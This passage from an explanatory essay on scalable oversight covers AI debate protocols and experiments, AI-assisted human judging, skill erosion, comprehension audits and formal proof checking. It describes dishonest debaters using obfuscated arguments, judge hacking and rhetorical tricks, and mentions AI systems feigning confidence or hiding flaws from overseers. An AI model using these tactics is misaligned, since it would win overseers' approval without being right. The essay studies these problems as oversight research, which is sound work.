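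But Bob can use the same tactic against a correct argument. If Alice's conclusion depends on 100 claims that are all true, Bob can say that each is 97% likely. An error of three percentage points per claim is hard for a human judge to detect, but Bob's figures imply only a 5% chance that all 100 are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a correct argument to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't overturn its conclusion. This requirement excludes proofs in which every step has to be right, but allows arguments that need only a majority of many separate tests to come out well.

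An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if she has a stable argument and knows the answers to the claims in it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains the protocol in simpler terms, and Irving adds in the comments that her argument must also be compact. The two systems also need similar abilities and knowledge. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to make arguments that he can't defend against.

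If Alice has no stable argument, she may lose even when she is right, but Bob can still defeat false arguments on average. The protocol is then less useful but no less safe. However, the natural way to make an argument stable is to collect many independent pieces of evidence. If they have hidden dependencies, a false argument can win, and nothing in the debate checks whether the pieces are independent. This is a serious gap for evidence like the ten safety papers that all rely on one assumption.

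Beth Barnes, commenting on the post, admired the mathematics but didn't think it should much change people's views of how serious obfuscation is. Barnes thought the protocol doesn't solve the examples that first revealed the problem. Barnes also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in those physics experiments had used poor tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

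*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts and states which are true. Bob can then either pick one of the parts at random for further debate or object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. If he objects and is right, Alice loses.

In one example, a claim counts as true if most of the correct papers in a field support it. Alice says that 66 out of 99 papers are correct and support her claim. If the claim is false, she must have lied about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie by checking one at random. After 16 random checks, his chance is about 99%, and he doesn't need to know beforehand which papers are bad. If Alice had named only 50 supporting papers, a single false one would have changed the result, and Bob would have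 had to check them all. The rules therefore make her lose if she relies on such a narrow majority.

Bob needs more runs when judging a paper takes a debate of its own. With three levels of such claims, a single run would have at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a liar, so he would need about 300 runs to be 99% sure of catching one. That is still far fewer than the 99 × 99 × 99, or nearly a million, claims at the bottom of the full tree.

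Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each individual question, not just on average like the 2025 protocol's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, which debaters can consult but not look inside. So this method still can't handle a long proof that fails if any step fails, unless researchers find something about human judgement that a protocol can exploit.

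### Early experiments

Irving and colleagues ran the first small test themselves. The judge was an AI program that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two AI debaters who could see the whole image each claimed a different digit and took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater won 88.9% of these contests. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater could adapt its lie to the pixels already revealed instead of committing to one digit beforehand.

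Later researchers mostly compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, while the judge asks it questions. Consultancy represents the ordinary situation of having only one adviser and not knowing whether to believe it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results of earlier debate experiments. In two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, short debates didn't help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, and in 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates of this kind also helped weaker AI judges. But Kenton and colleagues found that debate didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly when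 there was no hidden text.

When a text is hidden from the judge, debaters have something concrete to reveal, much like the list of numbers in the sum. But as with Ought's film reviews, the judge already has the background to understand the text and only lacks access to it.

### Debate and mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues, who hid nothing from the judges, tested whether debate could correct people who start out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. They recruited 507 people online and balanced the groups so that about half the people in each held a false general belief about their topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably also give the wrong answer to a question about 1970s American policy on them.

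The debaters were two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the statements over three turns of up to 100 words. People gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after reading the debate. For the two voting methods in the table, Carro and colleagues combined answers already collected from people who had read debates, counting each vote equally in one method and in proportion to the voter's confidence in the other.

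| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a group discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |
| Majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | .028 |
| Confidence-weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

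The p-value, adjusted here for the number of tests, indicates how easily chance could have produced a result this strong. Researchers usually look for a value below .05, and the gain from debate meets that threshold. Debate raised people's accuracy from below the 50% expected from a coin toss to slightly above it. That improvement is valuable for correcting misconceptions, but the resulting accuracy is nowhere near good enough for an editor who has to approve medical advice.

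Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate, which is bad for oversight. The table's comparison with debate is less reliable than it looks, because each row compares people only with their own earlier answers. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

Carro and colleagues' experiment leaves open whether a debate on one question also helps people with related ones, which would be useful because nobody can debate everything. They suggest that it does, because people who answered a related question after the debate did about as well as those who answered the debated one. But the 58.4% scored by the group with the related question wasn't significantly better than chance (p = 1.0), and the difference between the two groups could plausibly be anything from 15 points one way to 13 the other.

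Votes produced the most accurate answers. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when people discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate. More confident people were right more often. Among everyone who read a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% answered correctly, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. An overseer could therefore act only on verdicts given with that much confidence, but just 27.6% of verdicts qualified.

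In 2025, Rahman and colleagues had run a similar study of judges' prior beliefs. According to Carro and colleagues, its human judges gained less from debate but also started out more accurate. The AI judges did better when the researchers gave them a human-like persona, and with it they outperformed the human judges.

Carro and colleagues' own AI judges gave mixed results. When the researchers didn't implant a belief in the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate helps most when it gives judges new information, and the larger models already answered most questions correctly without it. This doesn't explain Gemma's drop, though a judge much weaker than the debaters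 may be unable to evaluate their arguments. A developer who replaces human judges with cheaper AI ones can't assume that the human result will carry over.

### Juries

A judge's mistakes are more dangerous when they are predictable, because an AI debater can exploit them to win the judge's approval without being right. This is called *judge hacking*. Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026, on theoretical grounds, that a jury whose members have different weaknesses could make it harder. Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several judges might work better than a single judge.

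In Carro and colleagues' study, the human votes support the idea, but the AI juries show how it can fail. When the jurors were copies of one model, discussion often led them to give in to the majority, whether or not it was right. In juries of three, lone judges with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while lone judges with the wrong answer abandoned it only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the jury to agree was worse still, lowering accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

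Juries of seven drawn from several models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% by discussing the debate. The jurors also had different personas, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models or the mix of personas helped. Adding more copies of the same model had no reliable effect, as one would expect if the copies share the same blind spots.

### Rhetorical tricks

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style alone can sway a human judge. They had AI systems debate who did it in four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the story, so they relied on what the debaters told them. The debaters could interpret the facts as they liked but weren't supposed to invent any.

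For each story the researchers made a plain debate and then versions in which one side used a trick:

- *anchoring*, which uses information from early in the debate to frame what comes later
- logical fallacies, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's argument
- technical or legal-sounding jargon that adds no substance
- *verbosity*, or making the argument longer

Liu and colleagues had the side with the right answer use the trick in some debates and the side with the wrong answer use it in others, so they could separate the effect of the trick from the effect of being right. They made four plain debates and 64 manipulated ones, and 369 people each judged one debate.

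The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (p = .002; plausible range 2.9 to 14.2). Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, and fallacies the smallest, at 7.1. But each trick appeared in only a fraction of the debates, so these separate estimates are much less precise than the average. No single trick had a statistically significant effect alone, and the study can't show whether some work better than others.

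The size of the effect also depends on how the researchers chose the debates. They first showed each manipulated version to six AI judges and kept it only if the trick changed at least one judge's verdict in the intended direction and none in the other. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore apply to tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and ordinary jargon or padding might have a smaller effect. But an AI system that learns by trial and error to win debates would select its arguments in much the same way, so the screened debates may be a reasonable indication of what such a system could produce.

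Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story used the same order in every version, so this compares two stories with two others, and some of the difference may come from the stories themselves.

Recognising a trick may offer some protection, but only 88 people, a minority of the judges, correctly said which side was using one. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, while those who focused on other things, such as motive, were right 46% of the time. Telling judges to look for physical evidence might help, or better judges may already do so.

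### Reading the two studies together

The two papers' findings are compatible, although their titles seem to contradict each other. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, and found that debate moved people towards the truth. Liu and colleagues compared plain debates with manipulated ones, and found that tricks moved people towards whoever used them. Liu's study doesn't show that people would have judged better without a debate, and Carro's debaters weren't trying out tricks on their judges.

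It is far from certain that the 8.6-point effect would carry over to Carro's questions. If it did, a trick by the side with the false answer would lower accuracy from 57.6% to 49.0%, about the same as a coin toss. The same trick by the side with the correct answer would raise it to 66.2%. The effects might cancel out if both sides used tricks equally well, but Liu and colleagues never let both sides use them at once. The study can't show whether the side with the false answer has more to gain from tricks, which is what matters for oversight. It also didn't test whether models trained through debate would start using them.

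Judges might resist tricks better if they followed a structured process. Liu and colleagues point to checklists that have made courtroom judges' decisions more consistent, and suggest asking debate judges to consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections separately before they decide. Weighting judges' votes by confidence might also help, since this did best in Carro's study. It would help against a trick that fools only some judges, but could make the verdict worse if the trick fools most of them and leaves them confident.

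## AI help for the judge, and the judge's own understanding

A judge can also get help from a single AI system, with no second system arguing the other side. In the simplest arrangement, the system points out flaws in a piece of work or gathers evidence about it, and a person makes the decision. The health editor's assistant might find a drug's official label and highlight its warning for people with weak kidneys, so the editor no longer has to know that such warnings exist. But the editor still has to decide how far to trust the assistant, and may get worse at judging this by relying on it every day.

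### The first assistants

In the first sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues had five people answer the exam questions and another five answer the timed questions about short stories. Each person answered 100 questions alone and a different 100 with help only from a chat assistant that often made mistakes. They could ask the assistant anything and restart the conversation whenever they liked.

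| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| People with the assistant, voting by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts or untimed readers (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the assistant scored about ten points higher than the assistant did alone, even when it was given the best prompting. They worked out some sensible tactics. On the exam questions, they asked for individual facts before asking for an answer, or asked about each option in a fresh conversation to see whether the assistant contradicted itself. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked for it in the text.

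The assistant also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. Average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. When the combined vote had a confidence of 99%, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time.

The human results in the table cover eight people. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who had beaten the best model without any help, scoring 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories. Leaving them out is defensible because the design needs non-experts, but it removes the people the assistant was least likely to help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers usually don't.

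Other researchers trained models specifically to criticise. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues published work on models that write critiques to help people evaluate AI output. OpenAI followed in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model for finding mistakes in computer code. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Critic models that report more flaws also tend to invent more of them. An experienced programmer can dismiss an imaginary bug fairly quickly, but a layperson may have no way to tell it from a real one.

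### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied which cases people should judge. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Careful human raters had already marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. People recruited online then judged the sentences, and so did an AI fact-checker that searches the web, picks out quotations and gives a verdict. The fact-checker checked each sentence 50 times. They measured its confidence as the share of its usable attempts that reached the most common verdict.

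The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and individual people were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy was only 60.5%, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine forms of help on the difficult sentences. People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict scored up to 86% when the verdict was right, compared with 71% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did worse than people without help, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Bridgers (2024) had warned about this pattern in the talk *Scalable Oversight*.

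Accuracy clearly improved only when people saw the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning and verdict. They then scored 79% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, up from 71%, and 64% on those it had judged incorrectly, no worse than without help. Showing two reports that argued for opposite verdicts neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored them.

Taking a majority vote of people who had the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the researchers compared these people with an earlier group, and many of them had probably done the task before. Practice certainly mattered by the final round, when the accuracy of people without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. In that round, the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing people the AI's full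 reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

The method also misses mistakes in sentences that the AI is confident about, because no person checks them. By the study's figures, about 167 mistakes remained at 91.3% accuracy, and roughly 125 of them were in those sentences. That may be acceptable for checking facts in bulk, but it's much less reassuring if the overseer is looking for a rare, dangerous answer, or if the AI system can learn to appear confident.

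### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An overseer who knows that an AI system is usually right expects its answer to be probably right before reading it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could still catch the system's mistakes.

In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI system's direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions, and people knew that it was right most of the time. They scored 55% before talking to the system, barely better than guessing, and 71% afterward. Copying its direct answers would have earned them 75%.

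Half the participants first read arguments from the system for both possible answers. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, though they did better on the questions the system had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which people ended up right although the system's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the system had switched to arguing for the right answer. In 40, people had caught contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from them. Catching contradictions takes skill, but it won't work on a system that is consistently wrong.

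In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time, and half also got a list of AI-written questions to look into. Experts thought each list for a wrong answer had at least one suggestion likely to point the researcher in a useful direction. The group with the lists scored 73% and the group without them 74%. After their research, both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

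These results seem to conflict with Bowman's, so Recchia and colleagues reexamined the earlier data. On the exam questions, people who had exchanged more than one round of messages with the assistant were less likely to be right. This may be partly because harder questions led to longer conversations. But it also fits a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and copy the assistant on the rest. Someone who is sure of 30% of the answers and copies a model that is right on 66% of the others will score about 76%, without judging any of the model's answers. This strategy is no better than copying every answer once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

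Expertise doesn't necessarily protect people from a bad suggestion. Ankolekar (2026) describes a study in which incorrect AI suggestions pulled radiologists reading mammograms towards the wrong diagnosis, however experienced they were. The way a system presents its answer may add to the problem. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that showing step-by-step "reasoning" makes a system look like a thinker worth deferring to, even though the steps don't always reflect how it reached its answer. They would discourage asking models to give users reasons at all. They report no new experiment, and their recommendation seems too sweeping, since reasons sometimes contain an error that a reader can spot. But the recommendation fits DeepMind's finding that people did best when they saw the evidence without commentary.

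Checking code more carefully isn't enough if people run the wrong tests, and knowing which tests to run is part of knowing how to program. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, as the agents wrote code. The participants tested the code and looked over the results, but they didn't run the checks that would have revealed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others.

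### How help can erode skill

That knowledge may fade if people stop using it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing about industrial plants and similar systems. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. But operators who rarely do the task lose the skill, and the situations in which they must take over are usually difficult. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on years of manual work that their successors never did.

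Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help stops people from learning a new skill. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding bugs and understanding how Trio works.

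The programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

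How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Handed over more and more of the work | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix bugs | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 minutes | 68% |
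| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 86% result is encouraging, because those people let the AI do the work and still learned. But the six patterns cover only about 26 people. They also chose how to use the assistant, so people who were already better learners may have asked better questions.

The experiment also covers less than an hour of learning, so it doesn't show whether people lose skills they already have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether AI erodes skills across a whole population. Companies' data on how people use AI don't measure what those people could do without it.

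Staff at AI companies describe something like Bainbridge's problem in their own work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, collects several such statements. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, said people there were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These few remarks may not be typical.

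Bodkin and colleagues also measured code review in public AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Over about the same period, reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of their earlier rate on changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. The rate would fall by roughly this much if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. Fewer comments don't prove that reviewers understand less, since cleaner code also attracts fewer comments.

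In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) blame the way developers design agents. Developers mostly measure an agent's speed, accuracy and output, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. A change that lets people approve work faster then looks like an improvement, even if they understand less of what they approve.

### A minimum level of understanding

Few people would give up these tools to stay in practice, so some researchers have tried to define how much understanding an overseer must keep. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this minimum the *Cognitive Integrity Threshold*. An overseer above it can do three things:

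- test an AI system's output instead of accepting it because it sounds plausible
- reconstruct the reasoning behind it when something goes wrong
- recognise when the task should stop or go to someone else

This requires less than the ability to do the work. A programmer may forget the exact commands of a language but must know the program's assumptions and how it could fail. A doctor may use AI for diagnosis but must still be able to list the illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms and notice when the evidence contradicts the AI's diagnosis. Lin and colleagues would test this by having the person work without AI, for example to find errors planted in a patient's chart or a bug planted in a program.

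Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse suddenly instead of declining gradually. On ordinary days the AI makes up for whatever the overseer has forgotten, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens. More reliable AI could make this worse, because people learn from failures and would see fewer of them. This is plausible, but they don't show that there is a sharp threshold or measure where it lies for any job.

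They propose three responses when an overseer falls below this threshold. An organisation can redesign the work so that the person does more of the thinking, for instance by having them write down their assumptions before they see the AI's answer. It can narrow the person's role or add a second reviewer. Or it can move the responsibility to people who understand the work. They warn that the first response easily becomes a formality, especially if the organisation still rewards speed.

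The health editor was never above the threshold for drug doses, so the editor has no lost skill to restore. The editor could still decide whether the answer is clear and addresses the reader's question, while a pharmacist takes responsibility for the dose. Lin and colleagues also think blame should fall on whoever has control. An organisation that asks someone to approve work they can't judge should bear the responsibility itself.

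### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose making this kind of test a condition for continuing AI research. Their October 2026 proposal covers people who direct AI systems' work at leading AI companies. Most of these people are experts, and the proposal is meant to keep them from becoming non-experts on their own projects.

In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and study it without telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice. The meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes and resembles an oral thesis defence. Different people may answer different questions, but at least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect of the work.

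The staff must thoroughly understand how they designed the work, how the software behaves and why they made their decisions. They must also know the findings and the analysis well. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows, since nobody fully understands that. During the meeting they may use AI tools to find and display documents, but not to analyse the work or produce answers. They must say if they learned something only after approving the work, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

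The auditors can give a pass, a conditional pass with gaps to fix by a deadline, or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause development of that piece of work and the release of any system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the staff can show that they understand the work. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. A failure wouldn't count against anyone in a performance review, since people who fear punishment have more reason to hide what they don't know.

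Auditors can't examine everything, so they would sample. If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. When only 5% would fail, the same 17 audits have a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a general loss of understanding, but they are poor at finding a single project that nobody understands. To find that project, auditors would have to follow warning signs, such as large changes that nobody commented on.

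An audit can also miss errors in work that people understand. The grading rules explicitly don't count mistakes of scientific judgement as failures, so a team could explain its experiment perfectly, draw the wrong conclusion from it and still pass. Both the team and the auditors could miss a flaw that an AI system has hidden well. The auditors would also miss projects that a company doesn't disclose, though training large models takes so much computing power that those projects would be hard to hide. The auditors must also know as much as specialists in the field. If AI research becomes too hard for any specialist to follow, honest auditors could still report that nobody understands the work, but they could no longer check a team's claim to understand it.

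Auditors may also depend on the company for access or income, which could compromise their independence. Bodkin and colleagues suggest outside supervision of the auditors and, eventually, legally required audits by auditors the company cannot choose.

No company has tried any of this. The proposed pilot would have two auditors conduct at least 22 audits over about three months, taking roughly 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of staff time. It would show how much time audits take and whether two auditors give the same grades. If the audits found no gaps, though, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy.

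### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring and medicine, be able to understand what those systems can and can't do. Bodkin and colleagues note that the law doesn't specify how well overseers must understand this. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) explains that developers must also design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

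The rule doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 14 requires a system that an overseer can understand, while the proposed audits would make people show that they do understand a particular piece of work. Someone can know a system's general limits and still be unable to judge its latest answer. The health editor may know that the AI system sometimes gets doses wrong, and may have full authority to reject its answers, yet not know which ones to reject. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that overseers need both the understanding to see when to step in and the power to do so. Otherwise an organisation can make someone responsible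 for preventing harm without giving them any real means to do it.

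## Checks that need no understanding of the work

An overseer who can't tell which answers are wrong can sometimes run a mechanical check that rejects them. A *proof checker*, such as Lean, is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. A test suite runs a program on prepared inputs and compares each output with the expected one. Programmers who reconstruct a program's lost source code can compile their version into a program and check whether it matches the original byte for byte. Each of these checks either passes or fails, and the person who runs it needs to know very little about mathematics or programming.

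The overseer also doesn't have to trust whoever did the work. The health editor has to worry that an AI system's answer about a drug is persuasive but wrong, whereas being persuasive doesn't help a false proof pass Lean's check. But the overseer still has to know exactly what passed, which can be surprisingly hard.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker takes definitions, a statement and a proof, all written in a formal language where every expression has only one meaning. The proof has to account for every step, including those that ordinary mathematical writing leaves for a trained reader to fill in.

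Lean users write some steps of a proof with commands that search for them automatically, such as one that simplifies an equation. These commands are complicated and may contain bugs, so each must produce a complete record of its steps. A small program at the centre of Lean, the *kernel*, then checks the record against a short list of rules. Under one rule, anyone who has proved "A" and "if A, then B" may conclude B. To apply it, the kernel only has to confirm that the A is the same in both places. If a command makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the record. Users therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the commands or the AI system that used them. Programmers have also written separate kernels that can recheck the same proofs.

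This solves the problem of length, because the kernel checks all ten thousand steps as strictly as the first. It also defeats obfuscated arguments, because nobody has to locate the flaw. For Lean to accept the argument about RSA-2048, a dishonest system would have to prove both that the number has no factors below X and that it has none above X, which is impossible because at least one of those claims is false.

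A pass means that the statement follows from the definitions and from Lean's axioms, the few assumptions it accepts without proof. Lean allows two obvious ways to cheat. A user can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which is meant to let them work on the rest first, or add an axiom that asserts the conclusion. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual standard for success, which is that Lean accepts the proof with no "sorry" and no extra axioms. A single command lists the axioms behind a proof and shows any "sorry", so a layperson can check this too.

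A formal proof may pass even when the written argument that people read is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues started with a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and gave it a bad proof that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factoring is wrong, since at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. An AI system doing such a translation revises the formal proof until Lean accepts it. Nothing in that process compares the result with the original, so quietly repairing a bad argument counts as success.

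### A counterexample that anyone can confirm

The *Jacobian conjecture*, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Some of these maps have no inverse, meaning no map that reverses them. Squaring has none because 3 and −3 both give 9, so the original number can't be recovered from the 9 alone. It has no inverse even close to zero, where its rate of change is zero. For maps with several inputs, the equivalent of the rate of change is the *Jacobian determinant*. If it isn't zero at some point, the map has an inverse close to that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map has an inverse of the same kind.

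In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable. He did so in a very casual post on X, which gave Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* its title. The map takes three numbers, x, y and z, and produces three others:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
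- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To confirm that this refutes the conjecture, a person has to check that the determinant is a non-zero constant and that the map has no inverse. Two inputs with the same output are enough to rule out an inverse. The mathematician Terence Tao gives three in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

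Anyone comfortable with fractions can check this by hand. For (0, 0, −1/4), nearly every term is zero, so the result is immediate. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first output is (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4), or −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4. The second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, both of which equal zero.

Checking the determinant takes more algebra. It combines nine rates of change, one for each pairing of an output with an input. Where x, y and z are all zero, only three of the nine are nonzero, and the determinant is −2. But it has to be −2 everywhere. Algebra software can confirm this by multiplying out the general expression, because every term that contains x, y or z cancels, leaving −2. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a few lines of Mathematica code for verifying the counterexample.

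Someone who distrusted the software's algebra could instead calculate the determinant at random points. The determinant is a polynomial of degree at most 18. If it were not always −2, and x, y and z were each chosen at random from a million whole numbers, the chance of getting −2 at a single point would be at most 18 in a million. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in the proof checker Isabelle and report that verifications in Lean, another proof checker, appeared on the day of the announcement.

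Finding the map was harder than checking it. Tao estimates that the determinant of such a map could have about 1,300 terms that vary with x, y and z, all of which have to cancel. Each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

Mathematicians also knew that the map worked before they could explain why. In Tao's explanation, the map amounts to multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear expression, with the other two making up the quadratic, so three inputs can share an output. Tao still has no completely satisfying geometric reason for one step, which he verifies by calculation.

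The conjecture is still open for maps with two inputs. A reader who heard only that "the Jacobian conjecture is false" wouldn't know that.

### Two proofs that fluids can blow up

Lean can't check whether a statement is the one somebody meant to prove. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes this check as the crucial part of verification that humans still have to do. Two results from 2026 show why it is hard for a layperson.

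Both concern the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smoothly moving fluid can "blow up", meaning that its speed in the equations grows without limit within a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that it can. On November 20, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had made heavy use of AI to prove that it can, too. Someone who had read in September that AI had solved the problem could reasonably wonder what was left to prove.

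| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the fluid from outside | Yes, a smooth one | None |
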